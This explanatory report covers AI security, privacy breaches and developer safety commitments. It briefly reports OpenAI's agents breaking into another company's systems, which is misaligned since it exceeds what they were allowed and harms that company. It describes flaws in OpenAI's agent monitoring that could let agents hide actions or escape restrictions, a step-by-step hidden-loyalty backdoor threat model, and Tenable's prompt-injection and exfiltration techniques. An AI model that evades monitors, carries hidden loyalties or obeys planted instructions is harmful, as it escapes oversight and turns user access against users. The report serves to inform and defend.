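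xAI published an explanation the following night, which Gizmodo quoted. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company named nobody. Gizmodo observed that the statement strongly suggested an insider but avoided saying that an employee was responsible. xAI did have a procedure for reviewing changes to the prompt, and it admitted that whoever made this one had got round it. By the time of Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company had reversed the change.

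Cheddar reported that xAI planned three remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to incidents around the clock. That team was meant to deal with answers that automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

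xAI had already had a warning. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported in February that Grok had been blocking results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That time the company did point to an individual, a member of staff who had previously worked at OpenAI.

Less than two months after xAI announced the remedies, an ordinary update made Grok go wrong again. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that fed into Grok, which brought old instructions back into use. One of them told the chatbot that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI saw the problem on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live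 for 16 hours before the company took the chatbot offline. Staff then had to run experiments to find which lines of the instructions had caused the behavior.

Nobody suggested that the July update was unauthorised, but it does show a weakness in the May remedies. A rule that someone must review every edit to the prompt will not necessarily catch a change elsewhere in the code that alters the instructions the model receives. Publishing the prompt has a similar weakness, because readers cannot confirm that Grok is running on the published text.

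Everything known about the cause of the May incident comes from xAI, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone senior approved the change. The incident was easy to spot because the chatbot talked about South Africa when users asked about other subjects. People might not notice a chatbot that speaks slightly more favorably of a particular politician or product, and only when asked about them. An expert quoted by Cheddar said it was "awfully easy" for the people in charge of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth the systems give.

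### Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring

Monitoring is supposed to catch misconduct that other measures miss, so a flaw in it can hide other kinds of tampering. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate the safety of AI systems, announced that they had found several vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August.

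The most serious flaw METR described could have let an agent hide hundreds of its recent actions from monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR also found two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents. OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, could in principle have escaped their restrictions and done anything that the person running them was allowed to do. At an AI company, an engineer's agent with that freedom might be able to change training code or the monitoring system. METR did not claim that any agent had done these things.

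Some of OpenAI's agents were outside the system altogether. CNA reports that the researchers estimated the system could cover only 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models that matched or exceeded it. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so the only assurance so far is the company's own statement. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary of their findings. OpenAI did invite the evaluators, though, and without their review the flaws might have remained.

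### Models with hidden loyalties

The most alarming alteration would be one that gives a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while secretly advancing the interests of a particular person, company or government.

1. Someone with access to a model's training can teach it to favour a hidden master.
2. The model can behave normally until it meets circumstances that testers are unlikely to reproduce, so it passes its tests.
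3. Companies, armies and government departments then adopt the model for important work, and each of them relies on those tests.
4. At a critical moment the model acts for its master in all of those places at once. It might leave a weakness in software that it writes, or withhold a warning.

If developers also use a model with a hidden loyalty to help train its successors, those models could acquire the same loyalty. A hidden loyalty would then be far more valuable to an attacker than a stolen model, because the victims would install the compromised model themselves and give it access to their systems.

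Some evidence supports the early steps. The fine-tuned Llama model complied with harmful requests only when its trigger was present, which is a simple version of step 2. An insider who works on training would not need to get documents into the training data through the public web, and the Grok case suggests that someone inside a company can bypass a review.

The rest is speculative. A fixed response to a fixed phrase is very different from a lasting aim that a model pursues in situations its trainer never foresaw. Souly and colleagues do not settle whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and they leave backdoors in agents to future work. The loyalty would also have to survive later training, and the plotters would have to keep the secret from colleagues who study the model every day. Rehearsing the plan would risk exposure. Even if the plan worked technically, a model that helps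 write software or draft reports would have only as much power as its users gave it, and people might check its work.

These objections make a hidden loyalty unlikely in any one model today, but they get weaker as organisations hand more work to agents and check less of it. They are also weaker when the plotters run the company, because the plotters can then decide who studies the model and what those people may see. The main reason to guard against hidden loyalties now is that the same precautions protect against poisoned data and careless updates, which are much better documented.

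### Defences and their gaps

Developers can protect a file with a digital signature. A program first computes a hash $h = H(f)$, which is a short fingerprint of the file $f$. In practice, altering even one character of the file changes the hash completely. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key. Before a server loads the weights, the system prompt or a piece of code, it recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. This exposes any change made after signing, but not a backdoor that was already in the file. Anyone who steals the key can also sign altered files.

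Requiring approval by two people makes it harder for one dishonest or careless employee to get a change signed. It works best when machines enforce it, so that a server won't load a prompt that lacks both approvals. xAI had a review procedure in May 2025, but evidently the prompt could be changed without following it. Two people can still collude, and a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it. No pair of reviewers can read 260 billion tokens of training data. The rule also slows urgent repairs, so companies tend to want an emergency exception, which an attacker can try to use.

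Tamper-evident logs make changes to past records detectable. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint, $h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$, so editing or deleting an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Even then, the log can only show whether entries have been changed. It can't show actions the system never recorded, which is why the flaws at OpenAI and the traffic outside its monitoring matter so much.

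A developer can also check that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests. The testers record the fingerprint of the weights they examined, and the developer compares it with that of the weights on its servers. The comparison must also cover the system prompt, the filters and the code that assembles the instructions, because the July 2025 failure came through that code. A match shows that the test results still apply to the running model. It does not protect against a backdoor that the tests missed, because the tested model already contained the backdoor.

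Developers have to rely on less certain methods against poisoned data, such as filtering the text before training and searching the finished model for triggers. Further training on clean data may also help, but Souly and colleagues found that its effect varied with how they had planted the backdoor, and they had too few cases to explain why.

All these measures assume that the people who run them are honest. The head of a company could order two employees to approve a change, have it signed and logged, and commission tests that skip the questions likely to reveal it. To guard against that, someone the company does not control needs to hold the test fingerprints and compare them with what is running.

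## What do users risk, and do breaches change their trust?

Ordinary users can check even less than outside evaluators. They can't see a model's weights, how it is monitored or a record of who has opened their conversations, yet they give the company that runs it some of their most private material.

### What users hand over

People have to describe their problems to get useful advice, so they tell chatbots about rashes, debts and failing marriages, often in more detail than they would give a friend. Employees paste in contracts, source code and customer lists. According to the security company Tenable, ChatGPT's memory feature is on by default and can save details that the user never asked it to keep. Those details then become part of the input for every later reply.

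Agents need access as well as information. An agent that sorts email has to read the mailbox, and one that books trips may need the user's airline account and a payment card.

A leaked chatbot conversation can harm a user long after the breach because, unlike a password, it can't be changed. A stranger who reads that a teacher has a drinking problem can try blackmail years later. The conversation may also expose people who never used the chatbot, such as the teacher's husband. An intruder who gains an agent's access can act in the user's name. If that access includes email, the intruder can often take over other accounts too, because many websites send password resets there.

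A leaked password can do more harm than a leaked chat history. Someone who uses the same password at a bank can lose their savings, while a year of questions about spreadsheet formulas would be of little use to a blackmailer. A chatbot password also gives access to the whole chat history. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached* reports that OpenAI blamed a leak of more than 100,000 accounts on malware on people's own devices.

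### Warranted trust and felt trust

Trust in a system is warranted when the system's actual protections justify it, but users can also feel trust for other reasons, such as a familiar brand, a reassuring privacy page or a lack of bad news. Most users have only these to go on, so they can easily trust a service more or less than it deserves.

Many customers now reach AI models through intermediaries that pass each request to the cheapest provider. The security researcher HD Moore tested the claim by intermediaries and providers that they store no customer data. Between July and November, he hid about two million decoy credentials in ordinary-looking requests to AI services and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, which summarises a report in Ars Technica, says that someone misused a decoy in three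 cases. In two of them, the report names the Chinese developer MiniMax as the malicious provider.

Moore's count of three in two million, or about one in 670,000, is small, but it is a minimum because decoy credentials reveal a theft only if the thief uses them. A provider that secretly kept every request but never tried the credentials would have passed his test.

Users' trust can also be misplaced when software works as designed. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared chats. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* that many users had unknowingly made private conversations searchable on Google. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, conceded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The public feed in Meta's AI app had the same problem, which Meta insisted wasn't a bug.

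Meta also had a bug. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) describes how a researcher, Sandeep Hodkasia, reached conversations that nobody had shared. Meta's servers gave each prompt an easily guessed number and did not check whether the person requesting a prompt was allowed to see it. Meta fixed this in January 2025, and TechRadar reports no sign of abuse. In the weeks before the fix, users trusted the chatbot as much as ever, though much of that trust was unwarranted.

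### The March 2023 bug

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. No attacker was involved. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, open-source software that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache.

The servers shared a pool of connections to that store, and each connection passed to the next user after returning an answer. If a request was cancelled after it had gone in but before its answer came out, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user could receive it. Usually the mismatch produced an error message, but when the leftover data was of the type the server expected, it looked valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI had made a change that caused a spike in cancellations, which made this rare fault frequent enough to notice.

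The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not say how many people the 1.2 per cent represented. It believed that very few people's data reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, added a check that data belongs to the user who requests it, and notified the people affected.

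### How the Italian case ended

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation ten days after the bug and imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on ChatGPT, a step that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls unprecedented. The Garante's concerns went well beyond the bug, to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data in general.

The resulting decision, dated 2 November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* gives two of the grounds: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and it had not told users enough. As a third ground, the Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March breach, as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires.

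The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it in full on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the judges never examined the alleged infringements, though the law firm thinks the practical effect is the same as if the Garante had lost on them. The trade news site PPC Land stresses that the court found only that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that the company was innocent. It also describes the fine as the only one under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product.

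Three years of proceedings produced no ruling on whether OpenAI should have reported the bug to the Garante. But the case shows that a breach can quickly prompt a regulator to act against a company, and that the regulator's decision may later be overturned for reasons unrelated to the breach.

### The breach at Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a data analytics company, to study how people used its website for developers who build on its models. In November 2025, attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, a fake message meant to trick the recipient into giving access. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) says that Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November, while OpenAI gives the date as 9 November.

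The attackers exported customer data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites and account identifiers. It contained no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, more than two weeks after discovering the intrusion, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and warned customers to expect convincing phishing emails.

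OpenAI first said the people affected were users of its developer service. On 19 December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It said it had already notified all of them. It never published a total.

OpenAI correctly emphasised that the breach was at Mixpanel and not in its own systems, but that distinction matters little to someone who gave OpenAI an email address and had probably never heard of Mixpanel. Whether trust in a service is warranted depends on every company that holds its users' data, and users can seldom name all of those companies.

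### One link to a private history

The most alarming of the three flaws has no known victims. In October 2026 researchers at the security firm Parameter Labs found that they could read someone's private ChatGPT conversations by getting that person to open a link to a shared chat. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, sets out the attack, which combined several ordinary web weaknesses:

1. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a chat. It runs that page in a restricted frame, which cannot read the main ChatGPT page around it. This restriction worked.
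2. The same chat contained an interactive graph. Drawing it loaded a mathematics library, MathLive, into the main page, and MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who had sent them.
3. The restricted frame sent MathLive a "keyboard layout" that was really a piece of web page. The main page displayed it, and the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT's rules blocked most outside scripts but allowed some from YouTube, and the researchers used YouTube to run their own code.

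That code had the same access as the victim's logged-in browser. It listed recent conversations, opened one the victim had never shared and sent part of it to an outside server. It could also have taken actions on the account. The most reliable version required the victim to click a preview button once, but in a later version opening the link was enough.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT*, the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI reproduced it and raised its severity rating on 21 October. By 26 October both versions of the website had a fix, and OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward. Parameter published its report on 28 October. MathLive changed its default settings on 31 October, which helps other websites that use it.

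Reports differ on whether anyone else had found the flaw first. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) says that Parameter found no evidence of attacks on real users. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) says only that Parameter reports none, and Cornelißen says that Parameter's report doesn't answer the question. The weaker wording is safer because Parameter tested the attack on its own separate accounts and, as an outside firm, can't search OpenAI's logs. Even those logs might not settle the question, because the malicious code made the same kinds of request as the victim's own browser.

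Attackers did breach Mixpanel but got nothing intimate, and the March 2023 bug mostly revealed chat titles to people who weren't looking for them. None of the three incidents is a known case of criminals reading users' conversations, but they show that such a theft was possible, at least for a time in October 2026.

### Prompt injection

Unlike Parameter's attack, which bypassed the model, prompt injection manipulates the model so that the user's own agent acts against them. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with a hidden instruction to collect all the user's contacts and send them out. The user never has to open the email. When they ask their agent to sort the unread mail, the agent reads the instruction and may carry it out, with all the access that the user gave it.

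In November 2025 Tenable published seven weaknesses and techniques it had found in ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025) describes each of them and how they can be combined to steal data. An attacker can plant instructions in the comments under a blog post, which ChatGPT reads when someone asks it to summarize the post. They can also set up a website on an obscure subject, so that ChatGPT finds the planted text when a user asks about that subject. A formatting bug let attackers hide instructions from the user while the model still read them. To get data out, attackers could disguise a web address as a link from Microsoft's Bing search engine, because ChatGPT treated Bing links as safe.

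The attack can also outlast the conversation. ChatGPT browsed the web through a separate component, and text planted in that component's answer entered the main conversation, where the model could follow it. Planted text could also get into the memory feature. Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* reports that an instruction stored there stays active after the user closes the app, until somebody removes it.

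OpenAI had fixed some but not all of these weaknesses when Tenable published. Its competitors had similar problems. The Hacker News lists attacks on Claude's connections to the Chrome browser and Apple's messaging and notes apps, and a technique in which one company's agent slips instructions to another during a legitimate exchange.

### How to read a success rate

A demonstration like Tenable's shows that an attack can work, but not how often. Testers measure that with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. The rate means little unless they also report which tools the agent had, whether the filters around the model were on, and whether the attacker could adjust the text after each failure. They also need to say whether they counted an attack as successful once the agent began to comply or only once data left the account.

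An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can try many times with little effort. If each try works with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, an attacker who sends one person a hundred different emails has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. At the same rate, if 100,000 agents each read a planted web page once, about 1,000 of them will follow its instructions. Real tries are not fully independent, since a defence that stops one email will often stop similar ones. The 63 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who only varies the wording a little, though it may be too low for one who learns from each failure.

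### Why there is no complete fix

Programmers solved a related problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. If a customer enters "delete all records" as a surname, the database stores the text without running it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and its reply can depend on any part of that sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user priority, but training only makes the model more likely to do so, and the software doesn't enforce it. Moshe Bernstein of Tenable called this a "fundamental weakness" in how models judge what information to trust.

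Developers also can't simply forbid agents to follow instructions found in documents, because users sometimes want them to, as when someone tells an agent to "deal with the list my manager emailed". The agent has to judge whether a list came from the manager or a forger, and attackers can study how that judgement fails. Filters that look for suspicious text can fail too, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways.

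Limiting what a deceived agent can do is more dependable. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if planted text reaches the model, the model has access to private data, and there is a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, however easily the model is deceived. But the trick with Bing links shows how hard it is to block every way of sending data out, and an agent that can't send anything may still delete a mailbox or give its user false information.

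Parameter's flaw had a definite fix, because MathLive's code can check who sent a message. Developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful, but no one knows how to add an equivalent check to a model. Companies have still kept releasing agents that read untrusted pages. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in 2025, Willison complained that the company gave too little detail about how it was dealing with prompt injection.

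### Do breaches reduce trust or use?

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The March 2023 bug, the Italian restriction and the Mixpanel breach evidently did not stop it from growing twelvefold. (The figures can't reveal anything about Parameter's flaw, which became public only in late October 2026.)

This growth is good evidence against the prediction that breaches of this kind would drive users away in large numbers, but it does little to show that they had no effect. If an incident had put off 5 per cent of the 100 million users for good, the loss would have been 5 million people. Growth that added 1.1 billion users would have hidden that loss within weeks.

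A better test compares people whom a breach touched with similar people whom it didn't. The March 2023 bug came close to providing one, because chance largely determined which of the active subscribers had their payment details exposed, and OpenAI wrote to them. If $N$ is the share of notified subscribers who keep paying and $O$ is the share of the others, the effect of the notice is

$$(N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}}).$$

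OpenAI had the records to make this comparison, but its account of the bug doesn't include it. The comparison would measure only the effect of receiving a personal letter, because both groups could read about the bug in the news and any general loss of trust would cancel out.

Surveys can measure people's stated trust in a service directly, which user counts cannot. But people often voice worries about privacy without changing their behavior, so a drop in stated trust after a breach would not necessarily mean less use.

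Someone can distrust a chatbot and still use it every day. Continued use shows that people expect the service to be worth its risks as they understand them, but they may not understand those risks well, and many will never have heard of Mixpanel or MathLive. Others have little choice because their employer picked the tool. Leaving doesn't retrieve what someone has already typed, and switching may not make them much safer, because Meta and Anthropic have had similar flaws.

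A count of weekly users also doesn't distinguish people who confide everything from people who only ask for recipes. After a breach, some people may keep using a service but tell it less. This would be sensible, but it could make the answers worse. For example, a mother who stops telling a pharmacy chatbot about her child's other medicines might get the wrong dose for that child. Too much trust is also risky, because users may give an agent full access to a mailbox that it can't protect.

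News of a flaw can also lower felt trust after the service has become safer. Users had most reason to worry about Parameter's attack before 26 October, when hardly anyone knew of it, and they read about it only after ChatGPT had been fixed. They could still reasonably take the news as a sign of other flaws. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported a different one in September. But the number of published flaws depends on how many people are looking as well as how many flaws exist, so a service with none published may not have been examined.

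### Protections and what they cost

OpenAI's most direct response to prompt injection is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It limits connections to outside services, which leaves a manipulated model fewer ways to send data out. It also removes much of what makes an agent useful. TechRadar reports that the setting restricts or disables live web browsing, Deep Research (a feature that compiles long reports from the web), Agent Mode and file downloads.

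Lockdown Mode also had a flaw. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's web page preview, which Parameter also used, let pop-up windows escape Lockdown Mode's restrictions. An attacker could have used those windows to steal data or show a fake login page. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers, but until then, users who had given up browsing and file downloads for safety were less protected than they thought.

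Other precautions are cheaper, but each covers only part of the danger.

| Precaution | Helps against | Does not help against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | Stolen passwords | Code that runs in a session after login, as in Parameter's attack | An extra step at login |
| Opening shared chats in a private window, logged out | Links that take over an account | Prompt injection through an agent | Some inconvenience |
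| Deleting old shared links | Strangers who come across them later | Copies that people have already made | The links stop working for everyone |
| Switching memory off | Planted memories and a growing store of personal details | Theft of the chat history | The user has to repeat background information |
| Removing names and secrets before sending | Leaks anywhere along the route | Clues in the remaining text | Time, and sometimes a worse answer |
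| Running a model on one's own computer | Breaches at a provider | Malware on that computer, and prompt injection | Hardware, and usually a weaker model |

Moore recommends the last two, or at least staying with a single provider so that fewer companies see each request. Deleting shared links is worthwhile because, as Infobae notes, they never expire and their owner can't restrict them to particular people.

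Nearly all of these measures depend on users recognising a danger before it harms them. A bank's lawyers will probably find Lockdown Mode and accept its limits. The teacher who asks ChatGPT about her drinking also has highly sensitive information to protect, but she may not think an advanced security setting is meant for her.

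## What have developers promised, and what does the law require?

Users can't inspect a company's defences, so they depend on what the company has promised and on anyone who can hold it to its word. The early promises were almost too vague to break. On 11 April 2023, three weeks after a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations, OpenAI launched a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. The announcement said that OpenAI invested heavily in research and engineering "to ensure our AI systems are safe and secure" (OpenAI, 2023). Even the theft of every model would not have broken that promise, because it committed OpenAI only to spending money and trying. Outsiders could much more easily check whether OpenAI paid the rewards it offered, which ranged from $200 to $20,000.

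Such a statement becomes a duty only when someone specifies what the company must protect and from whom, what counts as evidence, who examines it, and what happens if the company falls short. Governments and developers have filled in some of these details since 2023, though at least one developer has loosened one of its promises.

### Commitments to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) identifies two of the eight as security commitments. The companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights with cybersecurity, safeguards against insider threats and limits on which staff could access them. They also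 promised to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by offering bounties.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it didn't apply to the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Both groups said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. But no company had to report what it had done, and the White House set up no way of checking.

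In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which repeated both security items. The signatories also agreed to publish frameworks defining the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with its commitments, although each company set its own threshold.

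### What the frameworks require

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as an "if-then" commitment. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of the model's weights.

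The table below compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. SL2 and SL4 are levels on RAND's scale of protection for model weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger security | Models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that greatly speed up AI research | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber-attacks or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyber-attacks and AI research |
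| Attackers it should stop | Thieves without state backing, apart from sophisticated insiders; about SL4 is a recommendation for more dangerous models | No RAND level named | SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, rising to SL4 for automated AI research |
| Who checks | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases | An internal advisory group recommends, leaders decide, a board committee oversees | An internal governance body |
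| If the company falls short | It delays only in certain competitive situations | No deployment at High; at Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development | The levels are recommendations for the whole field |

Under all three frameworks, the company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its security is good enough, and nobody outside the company can veto either decision.

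Anthropic's exclusion of insiders shows that a footnote can change which attackers a security commitment covers. The company's main standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), was a set of protections for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. In its early 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would evaluate its ASL-3 security against non-state attackers trying to steal weights. The only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025, it amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

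Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. The comparison with jailbreaks is sensible, but one dishonest employee is enough for a theft, and a developer can't block a stolen copy the way it can block a jailbreak.

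In 2025, ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High capabilities triggered security controls under the framework, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones. The company therefore might not set its strictest standard until after it had built a model that needed it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards, including any better security it needed, were already in place and a follow-up assessment had been done.

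Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, separated what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 security for the most dangerous models falls into the second group. The company justified the change as follows:

1. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, the others may carry on with weaker ones.
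3. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.
4. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and it must then match their precautions. Neither situation is likely to arise often. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company in such a close race will seldom have clear evidence that no rival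 is about to catch up, and it can rarely see enough of its rivals' precautions to be confident in all of them.

The argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A company that pauses does fall behind if its rivals keep going. But weak protection for model weights helps any rival that might steal them. Anthropic therefore has more reason to keep a unilateral promise about security than one about filters that annoy customers, for example.

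In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this left "almost no meaningful commitments" about releases, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. This is slightly overstated, because three checks could embarrass management, though none of them can stop a release. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside review.

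One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

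Anthropic recommends that developers at that threshold have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to finish ambitious security research projects and keep central logs of all critical development work, but it does not promise to reach SL4. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether the November determination triggers that rule, because the determination is based on models that Anthropic has yet to build.

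Anthropic did slow down that month. Mathur reports that it moved the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic was evidently still willing to wait for better security under Version 3.0. But it chose this delay and could have ended it at any time, whereas the old policy contained a rule that outsiders could have pointed to.

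### OpenAI's pause on Astra

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks under its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

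OpenAI announced the result the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter security for its most capable models. The measures included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, stronger protection and encryption for weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

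The pause did not stop all work on the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

The new requirements were fairly specific:

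- Code written by a model had to run in a strongly isolated sandbox.
- Engineers had to arrange networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- Automated monitors had to watch every use of Astra with tools. If they flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity.

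OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also reported great cost and delay to its research, though some of this came from separate pauses after its agents broke into another company's systems in July.

This is the best public example of a framework working as its supporters hoped. A test result led to stricter security within a day, and work stopped because it fell short. OpenAI also acted when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it did not formally place the model at the Critical level until 1 September.

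OpenAI's handling of Astra also had the weakness that ailabwatch had noticed. OpenAI defined its stronger requirements in the weeks around the pause, when Astra already existed and was doing well enough in tests to alarm its developers. Setting a demanding standard is harder at that stage because every extra requirement delays a product that is nearly ready. All the public evidence also comes from OpenAI, which has not disclosed how many activities it paused or which ones it judged secure enough to continue on 7 August. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pause covered most of the work on Astra or only the parts that were easiest to stop.

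OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training its leading models without live internet access and holding a safety review before each new stage of development. It was less firm about who checks the company's determinations, which "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group but are not guaranteed to be.

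### Binding rules

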